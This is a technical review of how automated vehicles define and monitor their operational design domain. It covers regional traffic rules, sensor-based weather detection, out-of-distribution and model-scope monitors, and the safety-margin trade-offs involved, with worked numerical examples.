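A lane map can show which side to drive on, but a system also needs to know rules that the map may not contain. In *GeoDrive-Bench*, Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026) tested seven openly available vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 5,053 multiple-choice questions about traffic in six countries. The questions did not name the country, so the models had to infer it from clues such as number plates and road signs, then choose the answer that was correct there.

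One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 97.0% for the United States and 16.4% for Japan on questions about recognising signs and other features. A Japanese stop sign is an inverted triangle, and models often detected the sign but did not associate it with the rule. Supplying the relevant rule raised the score for Japan to 82.4%. The untreated models scored noticeably lower when given the wrong rule and failed to detect that it did not match the scene.

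The test has limits as a measure of driving. It covered only small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and no closed models. A real car could also identify its country using satellite positioning. A model can choose the right answer without being able to carry out the manoeuvre, or the reverse. Three of the models answered 45% to 49% of the questions correctly without seeing the image, partly because a cautious answer such as slowing down is often right.

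### How pedestrians differ

*Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024) compares how Spanish and Australian participants responded to an approaching automated vehicle in virtual reality, with four simulated pedestrians crossing from both sides of the street. The Spanish participants took more risks, and the simulated pedestrians influenced them too much even when the vehicle did not give way.

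If that difference also holds on real streets, a prediction model trained in Australia might predict that a Spanish pedestrian will wait when they are about to follow others across. But the experiment had only one approaching vehicle and no other activity in the street, so its results cannot be used to set limits for a real system.

*Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024) notes that earlier work mostly compared countries statistically without building predictive models. An operator can learn from such comparisons that crossing behaviour differs, but not how much worse a given prediction model would perform in a new country.

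### What regulators ask for

Under the draft UNECE guidance, the robotaxi might keep its ODD in city B if the operator has considered the conditions there. Different traffic laws or behaviour would, however, require an amended safety case. UNECE records no decision on the July proposal to remove the square brackets around this passage, so it is unclear whether the final guidance kept it.

The division makes sense because it lets the ODD stay a list of conditions that a vehicle can check, while requiring evidence about everything else. The division is easier to apply to laws than to behaviour. A manufacturer can compare two traffic codes and list the differences, but drivers in any two cities differ somewhat, and the passage sets no threshold for how much difference matters. It also refers to the system's ability to "comply", which fits a priority rule better than another driver's habit of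 pulling into small gaps. A manufacturer could make the requirement usable by stating measurable limits, such as the shortest gap its tests covered, and checking whether traffic in the new city stays within them.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators made a similar request in its February comments on the proposed global regulation (AAMVA, 2026). It asked the US federal government to consider requiring documents that show how an ADS handles regional differences in traffic law. It also wanted manufacturers to update their software when local rules change, and local authorities to have a way to tell operators about school zones, roadworks and temporary restrictions.

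AAMVA also supports mutual recognition, in which one country would accept capabilities a system had demonstrated in another. The two requests are compatible if recognition covers abilities that carry over between countries, such as stopping for an obstacle, and the manufacturer supplies separate evidence on local law. However, that evidence would cover only laws, and a system could obey every law in a new state and still misjudge how local drivers merge.

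### How companies prepare

To prepare for a new place, developers usually record local driving and retrain their models on it. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues give the example of Waymo, which announced in April 2025 that it would collect data in Tokyo through human-driven trips. This approach is slow and expensive, but it captures local driving habits that a map leaves out.

Wayve, a British company that develops learned driving software, toured 500 cities in 2025. According to Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, its large models could drive in new cities that resembled the training data, but the company still needed recordings of local driving where traffic patterns were distinctly different. It is hard for an operator to know in advance whether a new city will require such recordings.

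Waymo gives more detail about its preparations for winter in the United States. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a single system for all its cities, so that the software that drives in foggy San Francisco can also drive in snowy Denver. Waymo still collected tens of thousands of miles of driving in snowy conditions, tested on closed courses and in simulation, and planned to set rules for when its cars operate based on local conditions. Preparing for snow is only an analogy for preparing for foreign traffic, because snow is a condition that an ODD can list, but it shows that a company with one general system can still validate it locally.

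### Does broad training make regional specification unnecessary?

Training a driving model on data from many countries may give engineers less reason to describe each region separately. The data would include driving on both sides of the road, many kinds of sign and a wide range of driving habits, so a new city is likely to resemble something in it.

The studies of transfer between Boston and Singapore are weaker evidence against broad training than they seem, because most of their models were trained on data from a single city. They measure how much performance is lost when training is that narrow. The Bosch results favour broad training, since the model trained in both countries did at least as well in each city as the model trained only there.

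Jaiswal (2026) also argues in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* that variety matters more than quantity. A model trained on 63,000 scenes from two datasets had a prediction error of 0.228 on scenes from Miami and Austin, compared with 0.273 for a model trained on the same number of scenes from one dataset. But only the mixed training data included Miami and Austin, and the single dataset, treated as one geography, covered Singapore as well as US cities. The result is therefore weak evidence of how either model would perform in a city absent from both training sets.

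The vision-language models are a better test of the argument because they learned from very broad collections of images and text. They still did much worse on some countries than others, and giving them the right rule helped more than asking them to reason at length, which often lowered their scores. Ma and colleagues then used material from all six countries to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer without the rules as it would with them. Its score on Japanese signs and features rose from 16.4% to 97.2% without any rule in the question. Broad training can therefore include local law, but in this case someone first had to write down each country's rules.

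Broad training seems likely to reduce how much a manufacturer must retrain for each new city, but it does not remove the need to describe the city. A robotaxi whose prediction model has already handled 3-second gaps elsewhere may need no new training for city B, but its operator can know this only by measuring the gaps that drivers in B accept.

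## Checking declared conditions while driving

Even after an operator has studied city B carefully, the robotaxi must check on every journey whether the rain is too heavy or the lane markings have disappeared. Engineers call this ODD monitoring. Shakeri defines it as checking whether the COD measured by the vehicle's own sensors satisfies the ODD specification. The test is the same as on paper, but every value comes from an instrument that may be inaccurate, slow or broken. Shakeri notes that techniques for measuring the COD remain largely unstandardized.

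### From a measurement to a handover

The hypothetical motorway system described earlier has five rules. It may drive only on motorways, at up to 95 km/h, with visible lane markings, and in rain of up to 5 mm/h by day or 2 mm/h at night. Its runtime monitor, the component that checks these rules, first needs a value for each attribute.

| Attribute | Possible source | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
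| Road type | Map and satellite positioning | The position is a few metres off, on a parallel road |
| Speed | Wheel sensors | Very little |
| Rain rate | Rain sensor, lidar or weather service | Spray looks like rain, or the report is old |
| Lane markings | Camera | A tar seam looks like a line |
| Night | Clock and position | Very little |

The monitor then attaches an uncertainty to each value. Suppose the rain sensor reads 1.5 mm/h and can be wrong by 1 mm/h either way, so the true rate is between 0.5 and 2.5 mm/h. By day, the ODD permits every rate in that range. At night, part of the range is above the limit, so the monitor cannot determine whether the car is inside its ODD. Each rule therefore needs a third result, "unknown". If that result persists, a cautious design treats it as an ODD exit, as it would a missing measurement.

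Next, the monitor filters out brief fluctuations in the readings. Suppose the true rainfall rate is a steady 4.7 mm/h by day, and the sensor gives one reading a second with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.3 mm/h. About 16% of readings, or nearly ten a minute, will exceed the 5 mm/h limit although the car never leaves its ODD. If the monitor waits for three high readings in a row, and the errors are independent, a false alarm occurs about once every five minutes. This delays detection by two seconds after the first high reading. In practice, errors often persist from one reading to the next, for instance while the car follows a lorry through its spray, so the filter would work less well.

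Engineers can set different limits for leaving and re-entering the operational design domain. The system might hand over control when rainfall reaches 5 mm/h but become available again only below 4 mm/h, which prevents it from switching on and off repeatedly in steady rain.

Finally, the monitor triggers a response. The vehicle can continue with reduced abilities instead of stopping immediately. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews recent work on this degraded operation and concludes that "operational" and "non-operational" are too few categories. In one of the studies it cites, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that the timing of a minimal risk manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops both affect safety after a fault.

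*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) turns these steps into a safety argument for automated trucks that drive between depots. The manufacturer has to show that the truck classifies the attribute values correctly, that it recognises an ODD exit from those values, and that a recognised exit leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre. If each step worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, the truck would respond correctly to about 97% of exits.

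An undetected exit from the ODD may have no immediate effect, because the vehicle can often keep driving. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of an ADS that can still drive outside its ODD but could not perform a minimal risk manoeuvre there. If a component then fails, whether the vehicle can stop safely may depend on luck. Near a boundary, the vehicle could enter and leave this state many times unnoticed.

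### Why the monitor has to predict

Suppose the motorway system needs two seconds to detect an exit and ten to hand over to the person. At speed v, the distance it covers in that time is

d = v × (2 s + 10 s)

At 95 km/h (26.4 m/s), the car travels 53 metres during detection and 264 metres during the handover. If detection begins only when the car crosses the ODD boundary, the car will therefore drive at least 317 metres outside its ODD. If the person does not respond and the car then brakes gently at 2 m/s², it needs another 174 metres to stop.

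The car's own sensors often cannot see that far. In simulations by Eichenseer and colleagues, the camera detected objects up to 205 metres away by day. If it could recognise a fog bank at that distance, the car would reach the fog less than eight seconds later. The car would have the full 12 seconds only at 61 km/h or less.

The system can predict some departures from the ODD using the route and the time of day. A map shows where the motorway ends, and a road authority can publish planned roadworks. If the car is driving in rain of 3 mm/h and the forecast is for the rain to continue at that rate, it will leave its ODD at nightfall, when the limit drops to 2 mm/h. The system can request a handover minutes ahead, or decline to switch on if it could drive for only a short time.

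Other exits are foreseeable from a trend. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) describes a monitor that treats each measurement as a hidden true state plus noise and forecasts the ODD variables k time steps ahead. It issues a warning when

Pr(G_{t+k} ∉ 𝒢 | D_t) > threshold

Here G_{t+k} is the forecast set of values, 𝒢 is the permitted set, and D_t is all the data up to now. The design has a lower threshold for a standard warning and a higher one for a critical warning.

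Suppose the rain rate is 3.8 mm/h and rising by 0.05 mm/h every second. The forecast for 12 seconds ahead is 4.4 mm/h. If the forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.5 mm/h, the chance that the rate will then exceed the limit of 5 mm/h is about 12%. This is above the 10% threshold for a standard warning but below the 25% threshold for a critical one, so the monitor issues a standard warning. Six seconds later the chance has risen to 27%, and the monitor issues a critical warning, 18 seconds before the rain is likely to reach the limit. Raising the critical threshold to 50% would avoid some false alarms but leave only the 12 seconds the system needs.

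The ADS cannot predict a sudden exit from its ODD, such as when a person climbs out of a broken-down van or a radar sensor fails. It then has to keep driving outside its ODD until the human driver takes over, or perform the minimal risk manoeuvre itself. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence of how the system behaves in the seconds after such an exit.

### Choosing a safety margin

A driving function can allow for sensor error by handing over control before the measured value reaches the ODD limit. For example, if the daytime rainfall limit is 5 mm/h and the rain sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 mm/h, the function would hand over at a reading below 5 mm/h. Handing over early catches more exits from the ODD but also interrupts more journeys that would have stayed inside it.

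| Hand over at a reading of | Chance of missing a true rate of 5.5 mm/h | Chance of a needless handover at a true rate of 4 mm/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm/h | 16% | 2% |
| 4.5 mm/h | 2% | 16% |
| 4 mm/h | 0.1% | 50% |

These chances are for a single reading. The best threshold depends on how dangerous it is to drive slightly beyond the limit. If the manufacturer set the limit at 5 mm/h because its tests ended there, driving briefly at 5.5 mm/h may do little harm. But if the camera stops detecting pedestrians at that rate, even a 2% chance of failing to detect the departure may be too high. Needless handovers are also risky, because a person who has stopped watching the road has to take over at speed.

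A sensor with half the error would reduce both missed departures and needless handovers. With a threshold of 4.5 mm/h, it would miss about 0.003% of readings at 5.5 mm/h and cause a needless handover on about 2% of readings at 4 mm/h.

### Restricting the domain when a part fails

A car with a broken sensor may no longer be able to drive everywhere its ODD permits. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposes that the vehicle keep a representation of its ODD and narrow it while driving to match its remaining abilities.

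In Eichenseer and colleagues' simulations, adding lidar to the camera extended the detection range at night but not by day. If the lidar fails by day, the car can therefore continue at 130 km/h without losing detection range. At night, it could slow to the 120 km/h limit suggested earlier for a camera-only car instead of stopping on the motorway.

*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes how Colwell and colleagues divided this task. Health monitors check the vehicle's components and report to a manager, which works out the current restrictions and the resulting restricted operational domain. A separate monitor determines whether the vehicle is within that domain, and a supervisor selects the response, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

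Colwell's proof-of-concept implementation on the University of Waterloo's research vehicle shows that the architecture can run on a real vehicle, but the restrictions are only as accurate as the engineers' knowledge of what each failure does. Ten components that either work or fail have 1,024 combinations of states, and a sensor may degrade without failing, for example when dirt covers part of a lens. A manufacturer could handle the common failures individually and stop the vehicle for all the others.

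Colwell and colleagues left open how the driving algorithms should use the monitoring results. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* argues that monitoring should be an integral part of the system, not only a layer on top of it. For instance, a planner that receives the new speed limit can slow the vehicle smoothly before the supervisor has to intervene.

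### Translating an ODD into a monitor

To check an ODD during driving, engineers must turn the written description into software. Torens, Gupta and colleagues automate much of this step in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, using RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data. Engineers describe the ODD in a graphical tool, which exports it as a YAML file. A program then converts each limit into an RTLola trigger, a condition that raises an alarm when it becomes true.

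The main example is a drone with a neural network that detects people at its landing spot. The ODD permits altitudes from 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 m/s, and pitch and roll of up to 10 degrees either way. The altitude limits come from the training images, because people look too small from higher up and too large from lower down. Warning limits at 25 and 45 metres trigger an alarm before the drone leaves the permitted altitude range.

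The hardest part to automate was matching the ODD to the drone's data. The ODD gives altitude in metres above the ground, while the flight software records it in millimetres above sea level. In the published example, the limits of 20 and 50 metres become 200 and 230 metres, which implies ground about 180 metres above sea level. If an engineer forgot to convert the units, a drone flying at a permitted 30 metres would produce a reading of 210,000 and set off the alarm for the upper limit. Torens and colleagues still have to match variable names by hand for each kind of log file.

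The monitor found a violation of the altitude limits in logs from real drone flights. In a separate simulation of a Boeing 737, the autopilot's targets were deliberately changed to take the aircraft outside its ODD. These tests show that the translation works for four quantities that aircraft already measure well, but they do not give a detection rate. A road vehicle would need the same translation for attributes such as rain and lane markings, which are much harder to measure.

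RTLola specifications can run on board as well as on recorded logs, because a compiler can translate them into C++ or Rust. Torens and colleagues describe in-flight use as a later goal.

### Comparing what the car sees with a map

To monitor its ODD perfectly, a vehicle would need to know the true state of everything around it. Sun (2022), in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, calls a monitor with this knowledge an "oracle observer". A simulator can provide this information, but a car on the road has only its own measurements. The simplest alternative is geofencing, which checks whether the car is inside a permitted area. Sun objects that relying on geofencing too heavily reduces all the conditions in an ODD to the car's location.

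Sun uses a detailed map as a substitute for ground truth. From the car's position, the monitor calculates where lane markings and landmarks should appear, and compares this with what the perception system has detected. A large difference suggests that something is wrong. The monitor combines that difference with the rough type of weather in a Bayesian network, which also includes failure rates from earlier tests to make the warnings more accurate.

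Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose tests suggest a 5% chance that the car is outside its ODD in dry weather and a 30% chance in heavy rain. A mismatch with the map occurs in 80% of cases outside the ODD and 10% of cases inside it. After a mismatch in dry weather, the chance of being outside is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

In heavy rain, the same calculation gives about 77%. A monitor that requests a handover above 50% would do so only in the rain.

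The thesis also shows how tests can provide evidence about weather. Sun ran two learned driving systems in the CARLA simulator, 100 times on each task in each of 27 combinations of weather and light. The better system estimates quantities such as the distance to the car ahead before it acts. On a straight road at midday, it broke its safety requirements in 0%, 1% and 5% of runs in light, medium and heavy rain. In fog at night, the figures were 8%, 20% and 31%. Sun accepted only conditions with violations below 5% and an average distance error below 0.2 metres, which excluded all night driving. The rain grades are simulator settings, not rates in mm/h, so a car could not compare them directly with readings from a rain sensor.

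Sun tested the map-based monitor in CARLA and on recordings from WATonoBus, an automated shuttle at the University of Waterloo. According to *WATonoBus* (2023), the shuttle ran on weekdays for almost two years, and its software was designed to handle rain, snow and fog, including by detecting snow-covered kerbs. For the monitoring tests, however, Sun added fog, rain and snow to the recorded images artificially. This allows the same street to be compared in different weather, but it may leave out effects such as water on the lens.

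A mismatch can also mean that the map is wrong. Sun included a map error among the simulated situations outside the ODD, which is reasonable for a system that needs the map to drive. If a system that can drive without a map treated map errors the same way, it would hand over control needlessly whenever a road authority repainted the lanes.

### How well cars can detect the weather

The most detailed recent results come from cameras. In *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection*, Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise the type of weather and 11 related attributes from a single image. The attributes include visibility, glare, spray, water or snow on the windscreen, and whether the road is dry, wet or snowy. They collected and published 503,875 labelled images, and one of their networks runs in real time with fewer than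 5 million parameters.

The networks achieved F1 scores above 96% on the team's own test images and above 78% on several outside datasets not used in training. An F1 score combines the share of real cases that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. If both shares were 78%, the detector would miss 22 of every 100 rainy images, and 22 of every 100 rain alarms would be false. The gap matters for a car that moves to a new region, where conditions would be closer to those in the outside datasets. Combining many frames would help, but the benefit would probably be limited because a misleading reflection can last for many frames.

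The networks also grade precipitation only as low, medium or high, but a car needs a numerical rate to check a limit of 5 mm/h. Ouattara and colleagues cite a system by Zheng that estimates rain from fixed surveillance cameras with an average error of 0.89 mm/h. If the errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 1.1 mm/h. A car with this accuracy would have to hand over control at a reading of 3.3 mm/h to catch about 98% of cases in which the true rate is 5.5 mm/h. At night, it would have to hand over at 0.3 mm/h to catch a true rate of 2.5 mm/h equally reliably, which would rule out driving in almost any rain.

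Errors may be smaller in light rain, so this calculation is probably too pessimistic for the night limit. But the task is harder from a moving car than from a fixed camera, because the windscreen meets more drops than a rain gauge would collect in the same shower, and the software has to correct for speed. Ouattara and colleagues cite work by Carvalho on this relationship, which includes checks in a wind tunnel and on the road.

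Lidar can also measure rain. *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles* describes a method by Karlsson and colleagues (2021) that estimates rainfall from sequences of lidar measurements. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) reports that radar is generally more robust in rain than cameras or lidar. Radar is therefore useful for driving in rain but poorly suited to measuring it, because rain affects it less.

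Most ODDs contain many attributes besides weather, and training a separate network for each would take a lot of work. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models could recognise ODD attributes without special training. With such models, engineers could change the ODD by editing a written definition. The team collected ten images for each of 232 concepts, such as types of road marking and precipitation.

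One test compared four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best method supplied definitions, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and divided the task among five "experts", such as one for signs and one for weather. The test is limited as evidence about monitoring because each image shows its concept unambiguously and most show daytime scenes, whereas a monitor matters most when conditions are unclear. There are also only ten images per concept, so one mistake changes a concept's score by ten percentage points.

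The score on these images was recall, the share of real cases that the model found. Recall does not count false alarms, so a model that reported heavy rain in every image would score 100% for heavy rain. Ünal and colleagues also measured false detections in a separate test on Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of street images. Newer models would probably do better than the four they tested. Speed is another obstacle, since Ouattara and colleagues consider large multimodal models too demanding for real-time use in a vehicle.

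### Help from outside the vehicle

CEDR (2022), the association of European road directors, notes that a car's sensors cannot detect some conditions, such as hazards beyond the line of sight and freezing road surfaces that cause black ice. Its project on automated driving developed "distributed ODD awareness", in which roadside sensors and other outside sources supply attribute values to the vehicle. Kulmala (2023) lists road-surface attributes that such a service could cover, including friction, flooding, and surfaces cold enough to freeze if they become wet.

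For motorways, CEDR's *Traffic Management for Connected and Automated Driving* examined what information vehicle developers, traffic managers and maintenance crews need in three situations: a traffic jam that is clearing, an area of bad weather, and roadworks. The project ranked the attributes by importance and safety, and checked its priorities through a survey and workshops.

Maps can also deliver the result of a check. The NDS Association, which develops a digital map standard, has defined an attribute that assigns permissions for automated driving. A remote system can combine information from roads and other vehicles to identify an upcoming ODD violation caused by a temporary closure or bad weather. The same information can help an operator decide whether to pause a whole service before a storm.

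Data become less useful as they age, and CEDR notes that different attributes need updates on different time scales. A map of motorway junctions may remain correct for months, but by the time a weather report is five minutes old, a car at 95 km/h has travelled almost 8 kilometres. A report that averages rain over a large area can also miss a short, heavy shower. Each value should therefore arrive with its time, location and likely error, so that the monitor can treat an old value as less certain.

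Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues argue in *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness* (2023) that safe and efficient automated driving requires vehicles and infrastructure to exchange information. This is persuasive for black ice, which a car may otherwise not detect until it slides. But a vehicle that needs outside data to check its ODD must treat a lost connection as an ODD exit, and must be able to complete its fallback without that connection.

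### Can a system check the conditions for its own reliability?

A network that detects fog from camera images relies on images that the fog has degraded. If heavy fog makes the network unreliable, its reports of clear weather may be unreliable too. The monitor could then classify the car as inside its ODD when the fog has put it outside.

Recognising fog is easier than finding a pedestrian in it, so a network may start missing pedestrians long before it fails to recognise the fog. Engineers can test this by gradually increasing the fog and recording which task the network fails at first. The order may differ for other conditions, and glare or a dirty lens might cause it to fail at both tasks at once.

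An independent sensor gives better protection. Ouattara and colleagues cite a system by Jagatheesaperumal and colleagues that recognises road surfaces from the sound inside or around the vehicle, with up to 98% accuracy. Glare and fog do not make a microphone fail. But sensors that work differently can still fail for the same reason, since slush thrown up by a lorry can cover both a camera and a lidar.

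Outside data avoid that problem, and Sun's comparison with a map can expose a perception error without a second sensor. Both have weaknesses, such as old weather reports and outdated maps. It is therefore sensible to use several sources and have a rule for when they disagree. If the camera indicates dry weather and the rain sensor measures 6 mm/h, a cautious monitor would act on the rain sensor's reading until there is evidence that the sensor is faulty.

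None of these remedies helps when an attribute is missing from the specification. Torens and colleagues say that time of day and image brightness also belong in the drone's ODD, but left both out of their demonstration. Their monitor would therefore accept a flight at midnight as long as the altitude, speed and angles were within limits. Listing an attribute does not help if no sensor can measure it. They give the example of cobblestones, which a sensor may struggle to distinguish from concrete, and conclude that the learned component cannot be used safely when the vehicle cannot determine its ODD.

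Learned functions make such omissions more likely. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. The limits in a system's ODD may also differ from the limits of the data that matter to its learned components. Uber's test car in Tempe was within its declared limits when it hit the pedestrian, so even a perfect monitor of those limits would have raised no alarm.

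## Checking whether the learned component can be trusted on its input

To catch a failure like the one in Tempe, a monitor has to examine the learned component as well as the conditions around the car. Three questions then need separate answers:

- Is the vehicle inside its ODD?
- Does the input resemble the component's training data?
- Is the component's output correct for this input?

The answers often coincide, but they can come apart in six ways.

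| Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Output correct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The network misses a pedestrian half hidden by a parked car, a common sight in the training data |
| Yes | No | Yes | A horse-drawn carriage, absent from the training data, appears on a permitted road, and the network correctly reports a slow vehicle |
| Yes | No | No | A lorry lies on its side across a permitted motorway, and the network reports an empty lane |
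| No | Yes | Yes | Rain at night exceeds the ODD's limit, but the training data include such nights and the network finds every car |
| No | Yes | No | In the same rain, the network takes a reflection for a lane marking |
| No | No | Yes | Snow is missing from both the ODD and the training data, but the network still detects the car ahead |

A car can compare its surroundings with a written specification, and its camera images with a summary of the training data. It has nothing comparable for the correctness of an output, because a car that already knew the right answer would not need the network. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the set of inputs on which a network f is correct its model scope:

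D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the true answer for input x. Each network has its own scope, so retraining can change the scope while the ODD stays the same. A monitor tuned to the old network may then miss the new one's errors.

### Scores and distances

The simplest detectors use the network's own outputs. A classification network gives each class k a raw score z_k and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

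p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Softmax converts a classifier's raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, and the monitor raises an alarm if it falls below a threshold. If the raw scores are 4 for a car, 2 for a lorry and 0 for a bicycle, the probability for the car is 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4 + 1.0), or 0.87. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor accepts the output.

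Raw scores of 1, −1 and −3 also give 0.87, because only the differences between scores matter. But low scores for every class may mean the object resembles none of them. The energy score keeps this information. It is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores, which is 4.1 for the earlier scores and 1.1 for these.

Neither score helps if an unfamiliar object has the features that the network uses to tell its classes apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that has learned only to distinguish trucks from cars and confidently labels a dog as a truck. They also tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, detectors based on output scores also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar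 ones.

Other detectors measure distance in the network's internal features, the numbers that its layers compute from an image. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features e with the average features μ_c of each class and takes the smallest result:

s = min over c of (e − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)ᵀ

In this formula, Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features normally vary. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 1. An input that differs from the average car by 4 in the first feature and 0 in the second scores 4² / 2² = 4. An input that differs by 0 in the first and 3 in the second scores 3² / 1² = 9, so it counts as less familiar, although it is closer to the average in straight-line distance.

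Discounting features that normally vary a lot can hide unusual objects. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images. It compared them by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a network that classifies skin lesions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method was 31.5% higher for red ink marks, which resemble the lesions, than for black ones. Colour changes fell largely along directions in which the features already varied a lot. If driving networks behave similarly, a detector might overlook debris because it looks unlike any road user, but this study did not test that.

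Distance-based detection also fails when the network never learned the relevant features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis method achieved an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Disagreement and inconsistency

Engineers can also train several networks on the same data from different starting weights, and compare their outputs. If H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, the total uncertainty has two parts:

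H(average output) = average H(individual outputs) + disagreement

Suppose one network gives a 0.9 probability that a shape is a pedestrian and another gives 0.1. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each output has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The disagreement is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both networks give 0.5, the entropy of the average is still 1 bit but the disagreement is zero. The image itself may be ambiguous, as when it shows a distant figure at dusk.

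In *probly* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, such ensembles were clearly better than a single network at recognising images very different from the training data, though the images did not come from driving. An ensemble of five networks also needs about five times the computing power of a single network. Monte Carlo dropout stores only one network and runs it repeatedly, randomly switching off some of its units each time.

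Networks trained on the same recordings can share the same mistake. If lorries keep to the right in nearly all the data, every network in the ensemble may misjudge a lorry on the left in the same way, and the networks will disagree little. Li and colleagues raise the related objection that more training data shrinks the networks' remaining differences, even though unfamiliar objects still exist. In their experiment with a simple approximation of an ensemble, more training data worsened the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

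A monitor can also check for outputs that contradict one another. In Tempe, a rule that counted changes in an object's classification could have raised an alarm while there was still time to brake. A monitor might also react when lidar measures something solid 40 metres ahead but the camera network detects nothing there. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) point out in *TRIM* that adding sensors only for monitoring is not always cost-effective in production cars. Consistency checks also miss steady errors, such as when every sensor's network fails to detect the same pedestrian in every frame.

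### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, published in April 2026 by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, assigns a separate monitor to each of the three questions. Their experiment concerns aircraft rather than cars and uses the runway-finding task for which Cappi and colleagues derived image requirements.

The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the permitted approach cone. The out-of-distribution monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edge content, and rejects images with extreme values. The out-of-model-scope monitor examines features from just before the network's output. During development, it draws boxes in feature space around the features that accompanied correct detections, and in use it rejects detections whose features fall outside those boxes.

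Dario and colleagues tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported a false one. The table gives percentages of all images, except in the last column, which is calculated from the others.

| Monitors | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
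|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors nearly halve the number of undetected errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that they complement one another. But undetected errors fall largely because the monitors reject 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have left undetected errors in 12.0% of images, compared with 10.5% with the monitors. The learned component is still wrong on images that pass all three monitors almost as often as it is across all images.

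The out-of-distribution monitor proved more useful when the team corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise or excessive brightness. Under the strongest noise, the network made errors in 81.6% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught all of these errors, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught fewer than 6%. With medium frosted-glass blur, however, the out-of-distribution monitor caught only about 16% of the errors. In the thickest fog, it caught nearly all the errors but rejected about 95% of the images, most of which the network had processed correctly.

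Dario and colleagues conclude that the false rejections are too frequent for safety-critical use. Road scenes would probably be harder to monitor because they contain many moving objects, while each landing image contains one runway.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives "model scope" a second meaning, under which an input is out of scope if it does not activate the internal features that the network's final calculation relies on. A monitor can test this without knowing the right answer, but an input that passes the test may still produce an error.

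### Using the ODD to estimate confidence

A car can combine the conditions it measures with the network's own uncertainty, so that it assigns less confidence to the same output in fog than in clear weather. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents such a method for automated valet parking, in which a car drops off its driver and then parks itself.

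The method starts with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian hidden by another object. A fault tree, a diagram that joins possible causes with "and" and "or", shows how the hazard could arise. The method links events in the tree to ODD attributes such as fog, illumination and speed, then converts the tree into a Bayesian network, the type of probability graph Sun used to interpret map mismatches. Suppose fog alone has a 10% chance of causing a missed pedestrian and poor light alone has a 20% chance. If the two causes act independently and either is enough, the chance of a miss when both are present is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%.

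The Bayesian network also includes the completeness of the training data and the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout. While the car is driving, the software enters the current conditions into the network and calculates how much confidence to place in the object detector.

Tracing each attribute back to a hazard gives engineers a reason for monitoring it. The resulting confidence figure is harder to justify, because experts initially choose many of the probabilities. The measure of data completeness is the share of samples that show relevant scenarios, so it ignores how varied those samples are.

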